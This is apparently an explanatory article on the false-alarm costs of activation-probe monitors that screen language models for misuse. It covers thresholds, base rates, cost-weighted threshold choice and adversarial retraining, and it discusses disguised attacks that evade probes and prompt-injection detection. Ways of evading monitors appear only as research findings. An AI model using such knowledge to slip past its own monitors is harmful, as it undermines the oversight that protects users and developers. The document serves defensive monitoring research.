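# False-Positive Costs of Hardened Activation Monitors at Deployment Thresholds

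## How an activation monitor turns a score into an alarm

An activation monitor is a detector for harmful use of a large language model, or for harmful behaviour by the model itself. It computes its score from numbers inside the model that is producing the reply, while an ordinary text filter works on the words of the conversation. AI companies use activation monitors to stop people from getting help with weapons or computer intrusion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google's monitors for cyber misuse, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

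A monitor can fail by missing a harmful request or by raising a false alarm on a harmless one. Harmless requests, called benign traffic, make up almost all use of a deployed model.

### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces several thousand numbers for it, called activations. They encode what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it, and the next layer takes them as input. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as intermediate computations, normally "used, then discarded".

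A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. The simplest kind is linear. Write *h* for the list of activations at one token. The probe has a list of weights *w* of the same length and one extra number *b*, the bias, and it computes

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

which means: multiply each activation by its weight, add up the products, then add the bias. The result *z* is the logit. A fixed function, the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. The sigmoid never changes the order of two scores, so it makes no difference whether the operator compares logits or squeezed scores with a cut-off.

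To train the monitor, developers collect examples labelled "harmful" or "harmless", run the language model over them, and adjust *w* and *b* until the harmful ones tend to score high and the harmless ones low. The language model itself does not change. The labels determine what counts as harmful. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to find requests for help with cyber attacks, while McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, such as those about medical advice.

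Developers also have to choose which layers to use. McKenzie and colleagues used only the 31st of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one list, and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

In a linear probe, each activation contributes to the score independently of the others. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, which mixes them, sets negative results to zero, and may repeat these steps several times before the final weighted sum. It can therefore respond to a combination of features that mean little individually. This extra flexibility makes training less predictable. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their main probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data,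 partly because results varied so much between starts, especially for nonlinear probes.

### From token scores to one score

A conversation may run to thousands of tokens, but the operator needs a single decision about it. The monitor therefore has to pool the token scores, and the pooling method has a large effect on false alarms.

Taking the mean is the natural first try. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 in a row are harmful and score 0.9 while the rest score 0.05. The mean is 0.067, hardly above the background. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, dealt with this by using an exponential moving average, a running score that moves part of the way towards each new token score:

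running score = α × (new token score) + (1 − α) × (previous running score)

With α = 0.5, the value they used, the running score in the example climbs to about 0.87 after five harmful tokens. The prompt's score is the highest value the running score reaches, so the harmful passage now produces a high score however long the rest of the prompt is.

Taking the maximum also causes false alarms, because the running score has many chances to spike in a long harmless prompt and a single spike can trigger an alarm. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on very long prompts, using thresholds they had set on short inputs. The linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of the attacks in these prompts and flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts. The moving-average version missed only 1.73% of the attacks but flagged 13.55% of the harmless prompts.

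Scores can also be pooled with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that does this within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the long-prompt attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts, a much better balance than either linear version achieved. Their probe is also nonlinear, so the pooling probably explains only part of the improvement.

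Some monitors score an exchange (the user's prompt and the model's reply) while the model is still writing, and a single alarm cuts off the rest of the reply. To prevent one odd token from getting a whole exchange flagged, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged logits over windows of 16 tokens during training. They also used a training penalty that is largest for confident alarms in harmless exchanges. In live use they replaced the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

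### The threshold and the two error rates

The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm on every item that scores above it. How the system responds to an alarm is a separate choice. It may refuse the request or pass the item to a second detector that uses more compute.

Two rates describe how a monitor behaves at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that it flags. Take an invented test set of 10,000 benign and 100 harmful items, and one probe at two thresholds:

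| Threshold | Alarms on 10,000 benign items | Alarms on 100 harmful items | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 90 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 1% | 60% |

Each row is an operating point, the monitor's FPR and TPR at that threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 flags 400 fewer benign items but misses 30 more harmful ones. The probe's weights and each item's score are the same in both rows.

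The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. At the threshold of 0.8, the FPR is 1%, but 100 of the 160 alarms are false because the test set has many more benign items than harmful ones.

Operators often choose the threshold to meet a target FPR. They decide on the highest FPR they will accept, called the false-positive budget, and score a calibration set of benign examples. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile of those scores. For a budget of 1%, it is the score that 99% of the calibration examples do not exceed. If the 10,000 benign items above were the calibration set, 100 of them would exceed the threshold.

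The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from a threshold so high that nothing triggers an alarm, where both rates are 0%, to one so low that everything does, where both are 100%. Changing the threshold moves the monitor to another point on the same curve, while a new probe has its own curve.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like it because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, usually with a low FPR, and performance there has little effect on AUROC because FPRs below 1% cover only one hundredth of the plot's width. A monitor that caught nothing until its FPR reached 1%,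 and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 0.5%.

Real probes show a milder form of this problem. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-2, an older Meta model, and tested it on twelve families of published attacks. Its average AUROC was 0.950. Averaged over the families, it caught 70.5% of attacks when false positives were capped at 5%, and 36.3% when they were capped at 1%.

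In the representation re-use study, Cunningham and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve with FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They chose this over the TPR at a single low FPR, which they considered too noisy.

### Why developers use probes

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it. This works well but is expensive. According to the same re-use study, screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the monitored model could double that cost.

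A probe avoids most of this computation because the language model already computes the activations that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates the operations for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (numbers set during training). Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations, or about 377 thousand, per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has to run that entire model, at roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token. The classifier therefore needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

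The assumed dimensions appear to be wrong. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a configuration for the 27-billion-parameter model lists 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. With those figures, the probe needs about 667 thousand operations per token and the factor drops to about 12,000, which is still easily large enough to support the conclusion.

Whether a detector that uses little compute is also a good one depends on where the threshold is set. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes had AUROCs comparable to those of medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the compute. At an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither rate is good enough for blocking users after a single alarm.

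Anthropic's results look better for probes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people the company had asked to attack its models, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues had set both to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. But the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Two monitors with the same FPR on general conversation can therefore have quite different FPRs on chemistry students' questions.

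### Three ways to harden a monitor

Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output, but Tehabsim and colleagues point to earlier research in which adversaries who took the detector into account defeated monitors of this kind. Hardening is any change meant to keep a monitor catching inputs designed to evade it. Developers have three main ways of doing it:

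- training the probe on attacks, so that its weights take account of them;
- combining several detectors, so that an input that gets past one may still trigger another;
- lowering the threshold, so that weaker evidence is enough for an alarm.

Lowering the threshold has the most predictable effect on benign traffic. The monitor moves along its existing ROC curve, so the FPR can only rise or stay the same. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 back to 0.5 catches 30 more harmful items but also raises 400 more false alarms.

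The effects of training on attacks and combining detectors are harder to predict, because both produce a new score and hence a new curve. The new curve might be higher than the old one at an FPR the operator accepts, so that the monitor catches more attacks for the same number of false alarms, or it might be higher only at FPRs that no operator would accept. Counting the extra attacks caught is not enough to tell which has happened. Someone has to run the hardened monitor on benign traffic at its deployment threshold and count the alarms.

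## Why deployed monitors need false-positive rates of one percent or less

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce a hundred thousand false alarms a day on a busy service, because nearly all the traffic is benign. Harmful exchanges are so rare that catching every one would hardly change the total number of alarms.

### Rare harm makes most alarms false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, is then 1 in 100,000. A monitor with a TPR of 90% catches 90 of the 100. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. At an FPR of 0.05%, close to the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's production system, the monitor raises about 5,000 false alarms, and about 1.8% of all its alarms are correct.

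The share of alarms that are right is called precision. It follows from the base rate and the monitor's operating point:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

A higher TPR barely improves precision when harm is this rare. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1% would raise precision from 0.09% to 0.10%. For half the alarms to be correct at a TPR of 90%, the FPR would have to fall to 0.0009%, or one false alarm in about 110,000 benign exchanges.

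Published tests often contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does, so they understate the problem of false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. These read records of tool calls instead of activations, but the same arithmetic applies to activation monitors.

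One monitor had an AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and attacks made up 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of hard negatives, which are benign items that closely resemble harmful ones, precision moved between 3.9% and 11.7%. A ready-made monitor built on a language model had an AUROC of 0.930 on a different benchmark, yet its precision at the same 2% attack rate was 9.6%.

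An FPR of 1% is much less of a problem where harm is common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict bad behaviour by a language model, assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from the rate of malicious user queries. At that base rate, 89% of alarms from the hypothetical monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would be correct. None of the models in the benchmark came close to that performance, and according to *PreAct-Bench*, none combined a low enough miss rate with high enough precision for reliable deployment.

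Researchers often set the false-positive rate at 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues treat this as the stricter, deployment-oriented setting and report results at 5% mainly for comparison with earlier work. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) calibrates each monitor to a 1% rate on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, then repeats the comparison at rates from 0.1% to 10%. Researchers probably choose 1% partly because thresholds for much lower rates are harder to set reliably. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, the threshold for a 0.05% rate would depend on the five highest scores. For the invented service, though, a 1% rate still means 100,000 false alarms a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of each one.

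### What a false alarm costs

Companies don't always disclose whether a classifier reads activations or text. The consequences of an alarm depend on how the system responds, so examples of either kind are useful here.

The mildest response to a flagged request is to send it to a weaker model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and its next-most-capable model can answer most of the requests they block. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which sends suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2. A user whose request is wrongly flagged then gets a somewhat worse answer, or none if there is no fallback. False alarms affect some users more than others. OpenAI warns that developers and security professionals may have requests rerouted because their legitimate work resembles misuse.

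A false alarm does more harm when it affects the whole account, because it could degrade many later, harmless requests. Under the scheme OpenAI described, affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme that verifies their identity. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

A ban is harsher still. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. That figure is not an FPR, because Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons besides classifier alarms and most banned users never appealed.

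If people have to check every alarm, staff time is the limit. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, the invented service needs about 5,000 hours of review a day at an FPR of 1%, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. At 0.05%, it needs about 30 people. This is an old problem in computer security, where Stefan Axelsson showed that even small false-alarm rates overwhelm analysts at realistic base rates. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) apply his result to the screening of web requests in *Escalate or Close*.

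OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests how many escalations people can handle. AI News reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and escalated roughly 1,000 conversations to human reviewers. That is at most one run in 10,000, or about seven a day. Many of the escalations came from deliberate internal tests, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary work was even lower.

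Alarms can also interrupt work. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, there is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. Someone has to compare the agent's actions with the intended task and review the changes it made. A false alarm during a long task could waste hours.

A second automated check is usually much cheaper than any of this. OpenAI tells some users that a request needs additional safety checks, and offers to retry it with a faster model that may be less capable. The user loses some time, and the company pays for the extra computation. Kisielewicz and colleagues define their false-positive budget as the share of benign traffic that the second stage can absorb. They calculate that at a budget of 5%, the second stage costs more in total than the first if each second-stage check costs more than 20 first-stage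 checks. The same arithmetic gives a break-even of 100 first-stage checks at a budget of 1%, and 2,000 at 0.05%. An operator with a very expensive second check therefore has a reason to keep the FPR low even if no user notices a false alarm.

### The threshold that minimises cost

Once each kind of error has a price, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. The operator should flag it when

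*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

The monitor's score does not give *p* directly, because *p* also depends on how common harm is. Bayes' rule connects the two:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common this score is among harmful exchanges than among benign ones. Substituting the second line into the first gives the rule:

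flag when likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm) / (base rate × cost of a miss)

If higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, this is the same as choosing a single threshold on the score.

With the base rate of 1 in 100,000, and a miss and a false alarm treated as equally bad, the right-hand side is 99,999. A score must then be about 100,000 times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones to justify an alarm. Treating the two errors as equally bad is unrealistic for serious misuse. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to about 100.

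If every flagged score is at least 100 times more common among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones, the TPR must be at least 100 times the FPR. The TPR cannot exceed 100%, so the FPR cannot exceed 1%. This limit holds regardless of the monitor's quality. A weak monitor should raise fewer alarms, or none if no score reaches that ratio.

The highest acceptable false-positive rate (FPR) depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the FPR should not exceed 0.05%. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 or more, there is no such limit, and the best FPR depends entirely on how well the monitor separates the two classes.

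An operator can count a monitor's alarms but not the harmful exchanges it missed, so the base rate of harmful exchanges is uncertain. The harm from a miss is even harder to estimate, because it may include events that have never happened. A fixed false-positive budget lets the operator avoid stating these numbers, although any budget implies assumptions about them.

### How Google DeepMind priced the errors

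Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, attached weights to error rates instead of individual errors. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average on validation data, with these weights:

- 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic;
- 5 for the miss rate on attacks;
- 2 for the FPR on hard negatives, such as a question about how hackers carried out a well-known breach.

Kramár and colleagues weighted errors so that a rise of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as a rise of 1 point in misses or 2.5 points in false alarms on hard negatives. They wanted the monitor almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but considered occasional alarms on hard negatives acceptable. The lowest weight, 2 for hard negatives, did not affect the choice of threshold because their validation data contained no hard negatives. It mattered only when they compared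 finished monitors on the test data.

Each weight applies to a rate, and the false-positive rate covers vastly more exchanges than the miss rate, so weighting it ten times as heavily doesn't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. In the threshold rule, weights of 50 and 5 require a likelihood ratio above 10. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same threshold follows if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure would change with the base rate, but at any plausible base rate a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

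An appendix gives results for an earlier version in which misses had a weight of 1 and the other weights were the same. The required likelihood ratio was then 50. For the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, the error rates compare as follows:

| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms on short hard negatives | 6.71% | 2.01% |
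| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Missed attacks that a language model had disguised | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The lower weight on misses cut false alarms on ordinary prompts by more than two thirds. It also nearly doubled the number of short attacks that got through and reduced the share of disguised attacks caught from 58% to 30%. Most of the other probe designs showed the same general pattern. The threshold may not account for all of the change, because the weights also affected the selection from the 100 training runs.

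Kramár and colleagues chose their weights by judgement and revised them after seeing the effects. They considered the miss rates under the earlier weighting "extremely high" and raised the weight on misses to 5. They had also tried hard limits on the FPR but found the resulting jumps in the measure confusing. For an automated search for new probe designs early in the project, they used different weights, counting ordinary false alarms 50 times as heavily as misses, and graded each design by its worst weighted error.

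Other developers accept slightly more false alarms to catch more harmful content. *D²-Monitor* (2026), which covers monitors for diffusion language models, gives this as its reason for reporting an F2 score, which combines precision and TPR but weights the TPR four times as heavily. But precision depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set, so a good F2 score on a test set full of attacks is weak evidence that the monitor would raise few enough false alarms on ordinary traffic. *D²-Monitor* also reports the FPR, which doesn't depend on that proportion.

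### Lowering the threshold to catch disguised attacks

In the Gemini results, detection fell most for disguised attacks under the stricter weighting. This would be expected if disguise lowers an attack's score without making it look fully benign. Many disguised attacks would then score just above the threshold, so the monitor would miss them first if the threshold were raised. Hardening the monitor with a lower threshold should let it detect many of them again.

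Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were likely to be benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and reports that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier should reach only the low-risk material inside the margin. Anthropic expected the extra false alarms to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could release the model's other capabilities widely.

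How expensive such a margin becomes depends on how much the scores overlap. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, plain attacks have mean 4 and disguised attacks have mean 1.5, all with standard deviation 1. The table shows four thresholds, with false alarms for a service that handles 10 million benign exchanges a day:

| Threshold | FPR | Plain attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | False alarms a day |
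|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 76% | 4% | 5,000 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 20% | 100,000 |
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 99% | 50% | 670,000 |
| 0.66 | 25% | over 99.9% | 80% | 2.6 million |

At an FPR of 1%, the monitor does very well in tests on plain attacks but catches only 20% of disguised ones. To catch 80% of disguised attacks, the operator has to lower the threshold so far that the monitor flags about a quarter of all benign traffic. If all 100 harmful exchanges in a day were disguised, the lower threshold would catch 60 more of them and raise about 2.5 million more false alarms, or about 41,000 for each additional attack caught.

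In these distributions, a score of 0.66 is slightly less common among disguised attacks than among benign exchanges, with a likelihood ratio of 0.87. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold rule therefore supports flagging that score only if a miss is at least 115,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For a score at the 1% FPR threshold, a miss would have to be about 9,400 times as bad.

Real traffic may be harder for the monitor than this example. A normal distribution has very few extreme scores, but hard negatives could give benign traffic a longer upper tail. The operator would then need a higher threshold to keep the false-positive rate within 1%, and the monitor would miss even more disguised attacks.

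Lowering the threshold slightly can still be worthwhile where attack and benign scores overlap little. For plain attacks, moving from an FPR of 0.05% to 1% raises the TPR from 76% to 95%. But when most of the missed attacks have scores typical of harmless requests, it is better to improve the probe than to lower the threshold. A new probe that gave disguised attacks a mean score of 3 and left benign scores unchanged would catch 75% of those attacks at an FPR of 1%.

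Retraining can change a monitor's scores on benign requests. When Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the company gave no figure for the increase. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

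### When a different rate is right

A false-positive rate above 1% is acceptable for some monitors. At 1%, the hypothetical service raises about 1,100 false alarms for each harmful exchange it catches. An operator could reasonably accept that ratio, or a much worse one, if the harmful exchange could contribute to a biological weapon and a false alarm only means that the user gets an answer from a slightly weaker model.

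Anthropic made roughly this choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a less capable model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It says it blocked them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while it worked on a more precise classifier.

A classifier can have a very high FPR on biology questions and a low one overall because most people don't ask about biology, but the false alarms still burden those who do. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a more detailed set of rules and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rates, so outsiders can't tell how much protection came with the original false alarms.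 Professional biologists still faced blocks on subjects such as virology and toxicology.

A high rate of false alarms can also be acceptable when an alarm does very little. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers alarms that only make a model reconsider a reasoning step, and calculates that more than 70% of a monitor's alarms can be false while it still improves accuracy, although the break-even point varies considerably between models. This standard is much easier to meet for reasoning errors than for misuse. Faulty reasoning steps are common enough for 30% of a monitor's alarms to be correct, while only 1.8% of the hypothetical misuse monitor's alarms were correct, even at an FPR of 0.05%.

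A false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for a monitor that triggers automatic bans or stops an agent halfway through a long job. The rate per check must be lower still if the monitor checks the same conversation many times, because every check is another chance of a false alarm.

A low average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose security professionals account for 1% of benign traffic, and the monitor flags 5% of their requests but no other benign requests. The overall false-positive rate is then only 0.05%.

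## Training probes on attacks: when it flags more benign traffic and when it need not

When an attack gets past a probe, the obvious response is adversarial training, which adds the attack to the training data and fits the probe again. Retraining changes the scores of benign requests as well as attacks, because the same weights produce both. The retrained probe may catch the new attacks with hardly any extra false alarms, or it may catch them only by flagging more benign requests.

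### The training loop

Adversarial training of a probe runs in rounds:

1. Testers, or an automated search, look for harmful inputs that score below the current threshold.
2. Developers add these inputs to the training data with the label "harmful".
3. They run the language model over the new inputs and refit the probe's weights and bias on the old and new examples together.
4. They set the threshold again and hand the new probe back to the testers.

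*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes five such rounds for a classifier that reads hardware measurements instead of activations. The rounds produced 20 families of evasion strategies.

The loop approximates a minimisation problem. Write *s*(*x*) for the logit that the probe gives to item *x*. The usual training loss is log(1 + e^(*s*(*x*))) for a benign item and log(1 + e^(−*s*(*x*))) for a harmful one, so the loss is large when a benign item scores high or a harmful item scores low. Ordinary training minimises the average of these losses. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each harmful item with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

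minimise over *w* and *b*: average over benign *x* of log(1 + e^(*s*(*x*))) + average over harmful *x* of [ max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of log(1 + e^(−*s*(*x′*))) ]

Here *A*(*x*), the permitted set, is every version of *x* that the attacker may submit, for example every rewording that still asks for the same thing. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) defines a worst-case loss of the same form for training language models themselves. Nobody can search every rewording, so testers approximate the true maximum with the inputs they find.

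For a linear probe, the maximum has an exact answer if the permitted set consists of all changes to the activations up to some length ε. The most damaging change points directly against the weights and lowers the logit by ε‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. The loss on a harmful item becomes

log(1 + e^(−(*s*(*x*) − ε‖*w*‖)))

which is the ordinary loss for an item whose logit is ε‖*w*‖ lower. Raising the bias *b* is one way to compensate, but it raises every benign score by the same amount.

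The benign half of the objective only weakly counteracts this, because it averages over the benign examples in the training set and has no worst-case term. If the training set lacks some kind of benign text, the probe can give that text a very high score without increasing the loss.

Attackers who adapt to a retrained monitor can still evade it, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce such attackers' success rate.

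### What refitting can and cannot achieve

In the earlier example, benign scores have a mean of 0, plain attacks a mean of 4 and disguised attacks a mean of 1.5, all with standard deviation 1. At an FPR of 1%, the probe catches 95% of plain attacks and 20% of disguised ones.

Now suppose the activations also vary in a second direction, independent of the first. The original probe gives it no weight because plain attacks and benign text both have a mean of 0 there. If disguised attacks have a mean of 5 in that direction, a refitted probe can use it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.44 on the two directions, the refitted probe catches 90% of plain attacks and 89% of disguised ones at the same 1% FPR. Detection of plain attacks drops by 5 points because one weighted sum now has to detect both kinds of attack, but most operators would accept that.

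If disguised attacks do not differ from benign text in any other direction, new weights cannot help, and the refit can only raise the bias. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so at the old threshold the probe flags more disguised attacks and more benign text. Resetting the threshold to an FPR of 1% undoes the change, and the probe again catches 20% of disguised attacks.

Refitting on a small number of attacks can also make the probe worse, because those attacks may share an accidental feature that later attacks lack. If the refit gave the two directions weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and the second carried no information in live traffic, detection at an FPR of 1% would fall from 95% to 81% for plain attacks and from 20% to 13% for disguised ones.

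Even the successful refit can raise the FPR. The second direction may mostly encode the wrapping that attackers put around a harmful request, such as an unusual format, rather than the request itself. Suppose some benign text has the same wrapping, with a mean of 0 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The original probe flags 1% of this text, and the retrained probe flags 44%. If such text makes up 2% of benign traffic, the overall FPR rises from 1% to about 1.9%. A benign test set without any such text would show no increase.

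### Probes that flagged conversations without an attack

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this fault in real probes. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. A probe can screen each text that a tool returns to the agent.

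The usual way to train such a probe is to record agents under attack and take one example just before each action. The example is labelled "harmful" if the agent has just read injected text. The benign examples all come from other moments in the same runs. The harmful examples therefore differ from the benign ones in several ways besides the injection. They tend to occur at particular points in the conversation, the agent has usually just read a longer text, and the injected text often has a recognisable format.

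Kale and Vishwanath tested how well a classifier could do with these clues alone. They trained it on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without the model's activations. On applications included in its training data, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to that of real probes. A high AUROC on this test is therefore no evidence that a probe detects injections.

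They then built two kinds of hard negative for each attack. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's format but contains a harmless notice, such as one about a meeting moving to Friday. The tests covered six open models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

At the default threshold of 0.5, a logistic regression trained on the usual data flagged 41–80% of clean twins and 92–98% of look-alikes, depending on the model. A probe built with a recipe from earlier work flagged more, at 67–89% and 95–100%. These are hard cases, but the logistic regression also flagged 14–34% of normal tool outputs, which is far too many for deployment.

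### Matched benign examples as a remedy

Kale and Vishwanath changed only the training data. For each attack in the main format, they added its clean twin and a look-alike, both labelled benign. They also added the other moments from attack-free runs, and copies of the attacks without their formatting, labelled "harmful". With these additions, neither position nor format alone was enough to predict the label. They added fewer than 2,000 benign examples per model to the 12,000 to 19,000 already in the training data.

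When trained on this data, the same logistic regression flagged 4–27% of clean twins and 3–16% of look-alikes at the default threshold. Its false-positive rate on normal tool outputs fell to 3–14%. For harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, the median false-positive rate fell from 81% to 33%, although the training data contained no such instructions.

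Adding benign data helped most when it matched the attacks. Kale and Vishwanath tried each addition separately, with these median results over the six models:

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
| Plus random attack-free moments | 45% | 94% |
| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Plus clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

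Random moments reduced false alarms much less than the same number of clean twins. Clean twins did little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, so a developer needs to know which misleading clues the attacks contain before choosing benign examples to counter them.

In the two-direction example, adding look-alikes would make the second direction useless and return detection of disguised attacks to about 20%. For the injection probes, however, the median AUROC for attacks against their clean twins rose from 0.92 to 0.98, and the probe still flagged 96% of attacks without formatting, compared with 97% before. The activations evidently contained information about the injected request that the probe had not used when easier clues were available.

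Results at the default threshold exaggerate the benefit, because no operator would accept false alarms on 14–34% of normal tool outputs. Kale and Vishwanath also set a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The probe trained with matched examples then caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The same classifier trained without matched examples caught 91%, and the earlier recipe caught 79%.

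The 4-point gain from the matched examples is weak evidence of better detection. Each model had only 48 to 163 successful attacks, and the difference was statistically clear for one model out of six. The threshold's false-positive rate also varied, with the improved probe flagging between 0% and 11% of normal outputs on new tasks. The drop in false alarms on look-alikes is more convincing. At this stricter threshold, the median false-alarm rate was 2% with matched examples and 44% without them.

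The remedy worked less well in new applications. When Kale and Vishwanath trained on two applications and tested on the other two, false alarms at the default threshold stayed low, at a median of 6% for clean twins and 10% for look-alikes. But the probe caught only 58% of attacks without formatting, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

Detection in new applications also depended on where the threshold came from. These are the median shares of successful attacks caught:

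| Source of the 1% threshold | Matched examples | Same classifier, usual data | Earlier recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training applications | 82% | 69% | 80% |
| The new application itself | 74% | 82% | 87% |

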